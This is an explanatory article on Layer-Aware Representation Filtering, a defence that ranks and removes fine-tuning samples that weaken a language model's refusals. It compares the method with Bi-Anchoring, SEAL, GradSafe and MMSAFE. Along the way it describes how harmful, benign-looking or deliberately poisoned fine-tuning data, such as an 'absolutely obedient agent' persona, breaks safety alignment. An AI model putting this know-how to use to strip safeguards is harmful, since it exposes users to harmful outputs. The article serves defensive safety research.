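# Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF): removing fine-tuning data that weakens a language model's safety

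## How harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's safety

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF) filters the data people use to adapt a language model to their own purposes. Before training starts, it removes the samples most likely to make the model less safe, including samples that look harmless to a human reader. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Beihang, Wuhan and Peking universities, proposed the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*.

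### Fine-tuning, alignment and how researchers measure safety

The developer of a chat model first trains it to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Next comes safety alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A company or researcher can later fine-tune the finished model by training it on a smaller dataset, typically several thousand instructions paired with example answers, so that it writes better code or answers medical questions.

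A language model processes a text through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The vector of activations that a layer produces for a text is that layer's representation of the text. Texts that the model processes similarly tend to have representations that point in similar directions, so representations are useful for comparing texts.

Researchers measure a model's safety by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests. Another language model judges the answers, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that received a harmful answer. Papers use different judges and thresholds (some count only answers given the worst score on a five-point scale), so their ASRs are not directly comparable.

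Li and colleagues use three such lists. DirectHarm4, from Lyu, Zhao and colleagues' *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), contains 400 blunt requests in four categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail: malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built *HarmBench* (2024) to compare automated attacks on models, and defences against them, on equal terms. Its topics include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). HEx-PHI, from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), contains 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

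### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model's alignment survives fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on Dolly, the share was 12.1% for Llama-2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings, and higher learning rates or smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

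An attacker can do far more damage. In the same study, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But unlike an attacker, a firm that trains a tutoring assistant on ordinary data may not realize that it has weakened the model's alignment, and may keep relying on it.

The problem also affects newer models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly samples, and its safety score fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. They also tracked the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and found that these drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would have pushed them. The score dropped only to 4.0 while most of the drift took place, then fell sharply. A safety check early in such a run could therefore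 give a reassuring result.

It is less clear why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its alignment, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on benign data, its representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but a measure of its tendency to comply rose considerably. This suggests that the model still represents harmful requests as distinct but is more likely to answer them.

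An average over a whole dataset does not show which samples weaken safety. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tried to identify them. They first used keywords to remove explicitly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining entries by their similarity to a few known harmful examples. They measured similarity in two ways, by representation and by gradient (explained below). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked entries, sent it 520 harmful instructions, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

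| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 samples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 samples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful samples produced an ASR of 65.8%, so 100 well-chosen harmless samples from Alpaca did at least as much damage. The "over 70%" figure that later papers repeat comes from representation-based selection on Alpaca, but *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes it to gradient-based selection, which reached 66.5%.

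Many of the chosen samples were lists, and others were maths problems. To test whether the format itself matters, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca samples as numbered or bulleted lists. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the subject matter stayed the same. Fine-tuning on 100 random maths samples gave an ASR of 56.3%. The researchers conjecture that alignment depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so that training on lists shifts the model's opening from an apology to "1. The first step is".

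### What counts as safety-degrading data

Li and colleagues use the term "safety-degrading data" for training samples that contain no harmful content but make a model more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning. A reader can check a sample for harmful content by looking at it, but its effect on the model shows only after training. These experiments measure that effect for 100 or 1,000 samples at once, so calling any single sample safety-degrading is an inference from its rank.

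The effect also depends on the model, but it partly carries over from one model to another. The 100 Alpaca samples that He and colleagues selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat's representations raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random samples. The gap was smaller for Google's Gemma-7B, at 49.3% compared with 34.2%.

One of those samples asks the model to "Generate a list of 5 ways to motivate yourself." The answer lists five numbered tips, such as setting small goals, taking breaks and rewarding oneself for successes. It differs from openly harmful samples, which pair a harmful request with an answer that fulfils it, and from poisoned samples, which someone has deliberately written or altered to weaken the model's safety.

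Deliberately poisoned samples can also look harmless. Qi and colleagues wrote ten in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests, using a fixed phrase of agreement. After ten training passes over these samples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to 87.3% of harmful requests received the worst rating. The motivation list was not written to weaken safety, but Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately select entirely benign samples like it for that purpose.

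Content filters can do little about examples like the motivation list, because they judge the text itself and not how training on it will change another model's parameters. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. If it labels the list "safe", it is right about the text. Better filters do help when the data is openly harmful. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 such examples through moderation tools, OpenAI's tool flagged only 17% of the instructions, while GPT-4 flagged every example. The five tips on motivation contain no comparable harmful content for a better filter to detect.

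### Three earlier ways to find it

A useful filter therefore needs a way to predict how training on a sample will affect the model. Li and colleagues compare LARF with three earlier methods, Bi-Anchoring, SEAL and GradSafe, two of which use gradients for this prediction.

During training, the mismatch between the model's predictions and the answer in a sample is measured as one number, the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a sample's gradient describes the change that training on it would make to the model.

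He and colleagues use a standard approximation to connect this with safety. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a sample $z$, which leaves it with parameters $\theta'$. The loss on some other text $z'$ then falls by about

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If $z'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, training on a harmless sample with a similar gradient will make that harmful answer more likely.

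Bi-Anchoring, the gradient method of He and colleagues, builds on this. It starts from ten harmful instructions, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. For every pair it computes the gradient of the loss over the first ten tokens of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), scales it to a standard length, and averages the results into a harmful anchor $g_{\text{harm}}$ and a safe anchor $g_{\text{safe}}$. Each candidate sample $z$ then receives the score

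$$\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle .$$

The ranking needed the safe anchor to work. With the harmful anchor alone, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca samples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top 100, so the ranking failed to identify the more harmful samples. With both anchors, the ASR was 3.8% for the lowest-ranked samples and 66.5% for the top 100.

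The method needs a gradient for every sample in the dataset. Li and colleagues found that computing these for Alpaca and Llama 3.1 took three hours on four high-end graphics processors, not counting the step that compresses the gradients. Reddy and colleagues have since computed simplified gradients for 939,343 samples in about an hour on eight processors, which somewhat weakens the objection about computing time. Li and colleagues also object that the method ignores everything after the tenth token, so an attacker could begin an answer innocently and put the harm further down. Extending the window would not easily fix this because, in their view, gradient similarity becomes less informative as the text grows longer.

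SEAL, from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, dispenses with harmful examples and trains a ranker instead. Every fine-tuning sample $z_i$ gets an adjustable weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, and the method looks for the weights that solve a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\omega}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta^*(\omega);z^{\text{safe}}_i)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

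The lower level, on the right, is ordinary fine-tuning on the $N$ weighted samples. The upper level finds the weights that make the resulting model best fit $M$ samples from a separate safe dataset. Solving this exactly would require a new fine-tuning run for each change of weights, so SEAL adjusts the sample weights and the model together in small steps. It trains one copy of the model on safe data and weighted fine-tuning data, and a second copy on the weighted fine-tuning data alone. If the first copy fits a sample worse than the second, the sample probably conflicts with the safe data, and SEAL lowers its weight. To save memory, the published experiments drop the second copy and treat its loss as zero. Finally, the user keeps the top-ranked samples, which made up 80% of the data in the main tests.

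SEAL takes a lot of computing time. Shen and colleagues spent 14 to 20 hours training the ranker, depending on the model they used for it, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full dataset. However, one ranking can be reused for every later run on the same data. SEAL also needs a large safe dataset, about 112,000 samples in the main tests, and Li and colleagues argue that a dataset that large will itself contain safety-degrading data.

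A more serious doubt here is that SEAL's main tests mixed 90,000 ordinary samples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. When Shen and colleagues tried a wholly benign dataset, the gain nearly disappeared. GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on all the data in 51.5% of cases on average, where 50% means no difference. On HEx-PHI, dropping samples at random did slightly better than SEAL.

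The third method, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), was originally designed to detect unsafe prompts, and it does not use a sample's answer. It pairs two unsafe and two safe prompts with the fixed reply "Sure" and computes the gradients. It then divides the gradients into about 2.5 million slices (for Llama-2 7B) and keeps those in which the unsafe prompts' gradients are similar to each other but different from the safe prompts' gradients. The paper calls the parameters in these slices "safety-critical". To score a new prompt, the method again uses "Sure" as the reply and measures how closely the prompt's gradient matches the unsafe pattern in those slices.

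GradSafe works well for its original purpose, and Xie and colleagues report that it beat Llama Guard on two benchmarks without extra training. When used to filter fine-tuning data, however, it gives two samples with the same instruction the same score even if their answers differ. This is a problem because the experiment with rewritten lists showed that changing only the answer can quadruple the damage. GradSafe is also slow, and Li and colleagues needed 5.3 hours to run it over Alpaca.

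Representations take less computation than gradients, since reading one requires only a single pass of the text through the model. The representation matching of He and colleagues did very well on Alpaca and less well on Dolly, but it ranked GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the wrong way round. The top 100 samples gave an ASR of 18.3%, while the bottom 100 gave 47.3%. He and colleagues attributed this to the fact that a representation does not describe how training will change the model. But their method used only the last layer and compared samples only with harmful answers. Their gradient ranking had also worked poorly with that one-sided comparison, until they added a safe anchor. Li and colleagues then asked whether a model's own representations could identify safety-degrading data, without gradients or extra training, if the layer were better chosen and samples were also compared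 with refusals.

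## How LARF chooses a layer and scores each sample

LARF first finds what Li and colleagues call the safety-sensitive layer, the layer that most influences the model's refusals. It then takes each training sample's representation at that layer and compares it with those of known harmful answers and known refusals. Both stages use the aligned model before fine-tuning, and a user needs to run the first stage only once per model.

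### Finding the safety-sensitive layer

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention module lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and the feed-forward module then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. If $r_l$ is the representation that enters layer $l$, and $A_l$ and $F_l$ are the two modules, the layer's output is

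$$r_{l+1}=r_l+A_l(r_l)+F_l\big(r_l+A_l(r_l)\big).$$

This makes it possible to turn one layer's contribution up or down a little without breaking the model. LARF multiplies the attention and feed-forward weights of a single layer by $1+\alpha$, leaves all other layers alone, sends the model a fixed list of prompts and counts the refusals, $c_l^+(\alpha)$. It then repeats the test with the weights multiplied by $1-\alpha$, which gives $c_l^-(\alpha)$. The layer's sensitivity is

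$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^+(\alpha)-c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

and LARF chooses the layer with the largest $k_l$. Dividing by $\alpha$ puts the two step sizes on a common scale. Li and colleagues did not go beyond 0.2 because many layers then began to behave erratically.

The 110 test prompts are over-refusal prompts, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill time". An aligned model already refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, so strengthening a layer could hardly raise the number of refusals. Weakening a layer could hardly lower the number on ordinary requests, since the model answers nearly all of them. Over-refusal prompts lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering, where a small change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other. Li and colleagues generated the prompts with an uncensored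 version of Llama 3.1 and discarded any that were actually harmful. To count refusals, they generated only the first 32 tokens of each reply and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot" or "Sorry".

They found these layers, counting from 0:

| Model | Safety-sensitive layer | $k$ | Difference in refusals if $\alpha=0.1$ | Difference in refusals if $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13 | 370 | 37 | 74 |
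| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 310 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 280 | 28 | 56 |
| Qwen2 | 25 | 210 | 21 | 42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 | 150 | 15 | 30 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 16 | 140 | 14 | 28 |

The last two columns convert $k$ back into numbers of prompts. Llama 3's value of 370 means that the strengthened model refused either 37 more of the 110 prompts than the weakened one, at $\alpha=0.1$, or 74 more, at $\alpha=0.2$. The formula keeps only the larger quotient, so $k$ alone is not enough to tell which $\alpha$ produced it. Either way, layer 13 has a large effect on Llama 3's refusals. The effect of Mistral's best layer is less than half as large, so fewer changed replies support the choice of that layer.

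For a model with 32 layers, searching layers 11 to 31 requires generating 9,240 short replies (21 layers, two step sizes, two directions and 110 prompts). Zhang and colleagues object to the amount of computation and to the reliance on a specially built list of prompts. The computation is modest because the search runs only once per model, but the objection to relying on one list is harder to dismiss.

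LARF took its scaling technique from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, by a separate team (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). They argued that a small block of adjacent middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They first looked for the depth at which the representations of harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge, then located the block more precisely by scaling layers and watching how the model answered over-refusal prompts. They wanted to freeze the block during fine-tuning so that training could not damage it. LARF scales one layer at a time, only reads representations from the layer it chooses, and leaves the weights free to change during fine-tuning.

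In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the safety-layers procedure on four models, including Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. The first step gave consistent results across ten datasets, but the scaling step did not replicate. They could not reproduce the published over-refusal results, and three different datasets did not lead them to a unique set of layers. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies and were looking for the boundaries of a block, so the failure does not carry over directly to LARF's search for a single layer. Still, it is unclear whether another list of 110 prompts would also have led to layer 13. For LARF, Li and colleagues used only one list, and their evidence for the layer comes from fine-tuning experiments, described below.

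### Scoring the samples

The second stage needs examples of what the model should and should not do. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories in the training data of Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence that also works on representations. They paired each instruction once with a harmful answer from an uncensored model and once with a refusal, which gave them two reference sets that differ only in their answers.

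"Illegal Activities" and "Privacy Violations" each appear twice among the 20 categories. Li and colleagues note that the categories largely cover the topics of the three benchmarks they use to test safety. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the references would work for kinds of harm outside these categories.

For every reference example, LARF feeds the instruction and answer through the model and takes the safety-sensitive layer's representation of the final token, a marker for the end of the text. Each token can draw on everything before it, so this one vector can reflect the whole answer, whereas Bi-Anchoring looks only at the first ten tokens. LARF averages the 100 vectors for the harmful answers into $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and the 100 vectors for the refusals into $r_{\text{safe}}$. It extracts a vector $r$ from each training sample in the same way, and computes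 the safety-degrading score

$$\text{score}(r)=\cos(r,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,r_{\text{safe}}).$$

Cosine similarity, written cos here, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means that the sample resembles the average harmful answer more than the average refusal. LARF sorts the dataset by this score, and the user chooses how many of the highest-scoring samples to remove before fine-tuning on the rest. The score has no natural cut-off, because a sample that scores above zero is not necessarily dangerous.

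The formula can be simplified. Writing out both cosines and collecting terms gives

$$\text{score}(r)=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}\cdot w,\qquad w=\frac{r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}-\frac{r_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{safe}}\rVert}.$$

LARF scales each sample's representation to length 1 and measures how far it extends along the direction of $w$, which is the same for every sample and runs from refusal towards harmful compliance. The score equals this measurement times a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

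An example with two dimensions instead of several thousand shows how this works. Suppose the average harmful answer is $(4,3)$ and the average refusal is $(3,4)$. Both have length 5, so

$$w=(0.8,\,0.6)-(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.2,\,-0.2).$$

A sample at $(5,2)$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the harmful average and 0.85 with the refusal average, so it scores about +0.11. A sample at $(1,2)$ has similarities of about 0.89 and 0.98, so it scores about −0.09. LARF would remove the first sample before the second. A sample at $(10,4)$ would score the same as the one at $(5,2)$, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

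A third sample, at $(1,1)$, has a similarity of 0.99 to the harmful average, higher than that of $(5,2)$, but it is just as similar to the refusal average, so it scores 0. A method that measured only similarity to harmful answers would rank it as the most dangerous of the three. Real samples can resemble harmful answers for many reasons unrelated to compliance, such as their subject or language. Subtracting the similarity to refusals of the same instructions removes much of what the two reference sets share.

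Refusals tend to be short, while harmful answers are often long and divided into steps, so $w$, and therefore a sample's score, may reflect length and format as well as willingness to comply. This need not be a flaw, since He and colleagues made training data more damaging just by rewriting answers as lists. Scoring along a single direction will also miss samples that weaken safety in ways that direction doesn't capture.

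### Testing the layer and the refusal set

To check the choice of layer, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca using the representations from each layer from 11 to 31 in turn. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring samples from each ranking and measured its ASR. If a ranking picks out harmful data, training only on its highest-scoring samples should weaken safety more than usual. The ranking from layer 13 led to the highest ASR on all three safety benchmarks. The scaling test had already shown that layer 13 affected refusals most, but this test was needed to show that it was also the best of the 21 layers for picking out harmful training data.

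The choice of layer also markedly affects which samples LARF selects. Li and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring samples from different layers. Those from the safety-sensitive layer overlapped relatively little with the rest, while the selections from deeper layers were increasingly similar to one another. A user who picked a late layer by default would therefore remove largely different data than one who used the safety-sensitive layer.

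Li and colleagues also report that, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the average similarity of Alpaca samples to both reference sets is lowest near the safety-sensitive layer and rises afterwards. They take this as a sign that safety-related features become stronger from that layer on. This evidence is weaker, because LARF ranks samples by the difference between the two similarities, and a rise in both does not show that the difference becomes more informative.

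The second ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes) dropped the refusals and scored samples only by their similarity to harmful answers. For Llama 3 on Alpaca, the 1,000 highest-scoring samples did less damage than those chosen with the full score, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring samples did significantly more. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Bi-Anchoring also needed a safe anchor to rank samples properly, so comparing samples with both safe and harmful examples helps with gradients as well as with representations.

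### One layer or several?

Li and colleagues began both the scaling search and the selection test at layer 11 because they assumed, based on previous work, that earlier layers lack "safety awareness". Their results therefore cannot show that layer 13 is better than, say, layer 9.

Two later groups searched all layers and reached different answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for the layer that best separates harmful answers from refusals, without scaling any weights. They chose layers 14, 14 and 19 for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each one higher than LARF's choice. A difference in numbering could explain this. LARF's layer numbers start at 0, so the output of its layer 13 is the representation $r_{14}$, and anyone who counts from 1 would call the same layer 14. If Zhang and colleagues also count from 0, their layers are the ones immediately after LARF's. Either way, searching the whole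 model with a different criterion led to the same layers or adjacent ones.

In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) extend LARF to datasets in many languages with a method called MMSAFE. They scaled every layer by 0.8 and 1.2 and counted safe responses to 2,000 queries in each of 18 languages. When they added up the results across languages, the most sensitive layer was 9 in Llama 3 and 8 in Llama 3.1, both outside the range that LARF searched. In each model, the second and third most sensitive layers had a substantial fraction of the top layer's sensitivity.

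Averaging over languages cannot fully explain the disagreement, because MMSAFE also lists the most sensitive layers for each language, excluding the shared layer. For English, these are layers 10 and 14 in Llama 3, and 2 and 15 in Llama 3.1. LARF could not have chosen layers 2 or 10, but it tested 14 and 15 and still chose 13. MMSAFE lists layer 13 for six other languages in Llama 3, including Spanish and Russian, but for no language in Llama 3.1.

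The probing prompts may explain part of this. LARF used only harmless queries that sound dangerous. Li, Song and colleagues describe their queries as harmful, although half of MMSAFE's queries come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. An aligned model already refuses most requests in the harmful half, so the number of refusals can mainly go down. A layer might then rank high because disturbing it disrupts the model's understanding of the request, and early layers would be likely candidates.

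The formulas also differ in that MMSAFE takes the absolute difference between the two counts, while LARF keeps the sign. If strengthening a layer made the model refuse 60 fewer prompts, MMSAFE would rate that layer as highly sensitive and LARF would rank it near the bottom. No experiment has varied the prompts and the formula separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Li, Song and colleagues argue that several layers are useful because they carry different information. They examined Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into features that people can often interpret. For harmful requests, the features at layer 3 mostly reflected individual words such as "spying", and those at layer 7 mostly reflected concrete scenarios such as bomb-making. The features at layer 11 related more to harmful intent and deception, and those at layer 15 related more to broad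 kinds of violation, such as illegal activity or hate.

MMSAFE therefore combines the scores from three layers. For a sample $x$ in language $m$, it computes

$$s(x)=s_{\text{sh}}(x)+\lambda\cdot\frac{s_{1}^{m}(x)+s_{2}^{m}(x)}{2},$$

where $s_{\text{sh}}$ is the score at the layer shared by all languages, and $s_1^m$ and $s_2^m$ are the scores at the two layers most sensitive in that language. Each is the same difference of cosine similarities as in LARF. With $\lambda=1$, the default, the shared layer counts as much as the other two together. For an English sample and Llama 3, MMSAFE would add the score at layer 9 to the average of the scores at layers 10 and 14. If the sample is in a language that the search did not cover, only the shared layer counts.

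To compare the methods, Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the 20% of samples that each method rated least dangerous. They used two multilingual datasets and three multilingual safety benchmarks, and expressed the number of harmful responses as a percentage of the number after training on randomly selected samples. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were as follows (lower is better):

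| Model | Random selection | LARF | MMSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 56.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 | 51.9 | 41.1 |

The extra layers made little difference on the two Llama models, which Li and colleagues had used to develop LARF. The gains were larger on the Qwen3 models, but about half of the 8B version's gain came from one combination of dataset and benchmark, where there were 92 harmful responses with MMSAFE and 185 with LARF.

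MMSAFE also differs from LARF in more than the number of layers. It averages the representations of all tokens in the answer, whereas LARF as originally published uses only the last token, and it uses 800 safe and 800 unsafe reference pairs per language instead of 100 of each in total. MMSAFE's own ablation, which used either the shared layer alone or the language-specific layers alone, is a better test of the layers themselves. Neither was consistently better. The shared layer alone did well in several of the Llama 3.1 tests but was less reliable on the Qwen models, where sensitivity is spread over more layers.

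Using three language-specific layers instead of two increased the total number of unsafe responses in all three models tested (from 3,746 to 3,937 in Llama 3.1). For Llama 3, a single language-specific layer worked best. One well-chosen layer thus seems to capture most of the useful signal in the Llama models, while there is a reasonable case for combining several layers for Qwen3 and for multilingual data.

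## What the experiments show

Li and colleagues tested LARF in two ways. In the selection test, they fine-tuned a model on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring samples to see whether the ranking was informative. In the filtering test, they removed the highest-scoring samples and fine-tuned on the rest, as a user of the method would. The selection test produced very large differences in safety. Filtering helped much less in the original paper, though later groups measured larger gains on other datasets.

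### Selection tests

The selection tests used Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each fine-tuned on 1,000 samples from Alpaca or Dolly. The researchers used LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Llama Guard judged the replies. For Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, the attack success rates (ASRs) were as follows:

| Safety benchmark | Original model | 1,000 random samples | 1,000 highest-scoring | 1,000 lowest-scoring |
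|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 13.25% | 22.5% | 49.5% | 0.25% |
| HarmBench | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39% | 0% |
| HEx-PHI | 5.9% | 9.0% | 31.4% | 0% |

On DirectHarm4, 0.25% is one harmful reply out of 400. The table's starting value for HarmBench is uncertain. Li and colleagues give 3.5% for the original Llama 3.1 and 9.5% for Llama 3, while Zhang and colleagues give the reverse, so one of the papers may have swapped the two models. A rise to 39% is large from either starting value.

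Most of the increase came from requests for text such as disinformation, phishing messages, political campaign material or adult content. The ASR for "Physical Harm" and "Illegal Activities" hardly changed, so a user who tested only those two categories after fine-tuning could miss the increase.

Training on the lowest-scoring samples left the model safer than the original in 16 of the 18 comparisons across three models, two datasets and three benchmarks. The paper claims this for all 18, but Qwen2.5 became slightly less safe on two benchmarks after training on Dolly. The lowest-scoring samples are also those that most resemble refusals, so a model trained only on them might reach a very low ASR but start refusing harmless requests too, which the ASR does not measure.

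LARF's highest-scoring samples weakened safety the most in 15 of the 18 comparisons, tied in one, and lost to GradSafe's in two, although LARF is described in the paper's text as having the highest attack success rate (ASR) throughout. GradSafe's ranking was unreliable despite its two wins. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the Alpaca samples that GradSafe rated most dangerous produced an ASR of 7.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 41% for those it rated least dangerous. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test and found the same reversal, with ASRs of 9% and 43%.

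Bi-Anchoring came closer to LARF at picking out damaging data. Its top 1,000 Alpaca samples raised Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 to 49%, compared with 52% for LARF. It was much worse at identifying safe data in Dolly, where its lowest-ranked samples gave an ASR of 37.5% and LARF's gave 7.5%. Li and colleagues gave Bi-Anchoring the same 100 pairs of reference examples that LARF used, so better examples do not explain the difference.

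The comparison with SEAL is unusable because the tables for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring samples give the same SEAL figures. Two opposite selections from a dataset are very unlikely to produce identical results on every benchmark, so someone probably copied one set of numbers into both tables. Zhang and colleagues' selection tables contain almost all the same SEAL figures, so they don't provide an independent check.

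Zhang and colleagues' rerun of LARF largely confirms the original result. Training on the highest-scoring Alpaca samples raised Llama 3.1's ASR on HarmBench to 30%, compared with 14% for random samples, and training on the lowest-scoring samples again brought it to 0%. However, ASRs can differ a lot between the two papers. After training on 1,000 random Dolly samples, Llama 3.1's ASR on DirectHarm4 was 54% in one paper and 21.5% in the other.

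The rerun also included a ranking of the samples by how likely Llama Guard rated them to be unsafe. For Qwen2.5 on Dolly, training on Llama Guard's top 1,000 samples weakened safety more than training on LARF's on all three benchmarks (80% against 76% on DirectHarm4, for example). Dolly contains some questionable material that a content filter may detect, such as a sample that explains how to fake a fever to skip school. But Llama Guard was worse than LARF at identifying samples that were safe to train on. Training on the 1,000 samples it rated safest still gave an ASR of 51%, compared with 19.25% for LARF's lowest-scoring samples.

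### Filtering tests on specialised data

Selection tests show a larger effect than a user can expect from filtering, because they compare data from the two ends of a ranking. A user who removes a fifth of a dataset still trains on everything in the middle.

For the filtering tests, Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples each from Magicoder (code), PubMedQA (medical questions) and MetaMath (mathematics). They removed the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from each set, fine-tuned three models on the remaining 8,000, and compared the results with those from removing 2,000 samples at random. GPT-4o rated the replies to DirectHarm4 from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted towards the ASR.

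Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, removing data with LARF gave an attack success rate (ASR) 0 to 6 percentage points lower than removing data at random. The average reduction was about 2.7 points, or about 11 of the 400 replies. LARF was the most consistent method, since SEAL and Bi-Anchoring sometimes did worse than random removal, but its benefit was small. The paper mentions repeated runs only for the random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a one- or two-point difference is due to chance.

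Filtering barely reduced the models' usefulness. For every method, scores on the matching tests of coding, medical knowledge and mathematics stayed within 1% of the random baseline.

Three larger models, fine-tuned on PubMedQA, gave a similar picture:

| Model | ASR, random removal | ASR, LARF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 56.5% | 55.75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.5% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.25% | 20.25% |

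The improvement is three replies out of 400 for the first model and two for the second, although the paper describes it as consistent. Only the 72B model's result is large enough to suggest a real effect, and a fifth of that model's replies were still harmful.

### Larger gains on Alpaca and Dolly

Zhang and colleagues ran filtering tests on general-purpose data. They drew 10,000 samples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% that each method rated most dangerous, and fine-tuned on the rest. These are the ASRs on DirectHarm4:

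| Model and dataset | Original model | No filter | GradSafe | Bi-Anchoring | SEAL | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 58.25% | 52% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 78.75% | 71.5% | 53.75% | 50.25% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 17.75% | 16.25% | 15% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 74.25% | 78.5% | 66.75% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 59.75% | 60.25% | 43.75% | 34.75% |

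The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly, because two of the published rows for that combination exactly repeat rows for Llama 3.

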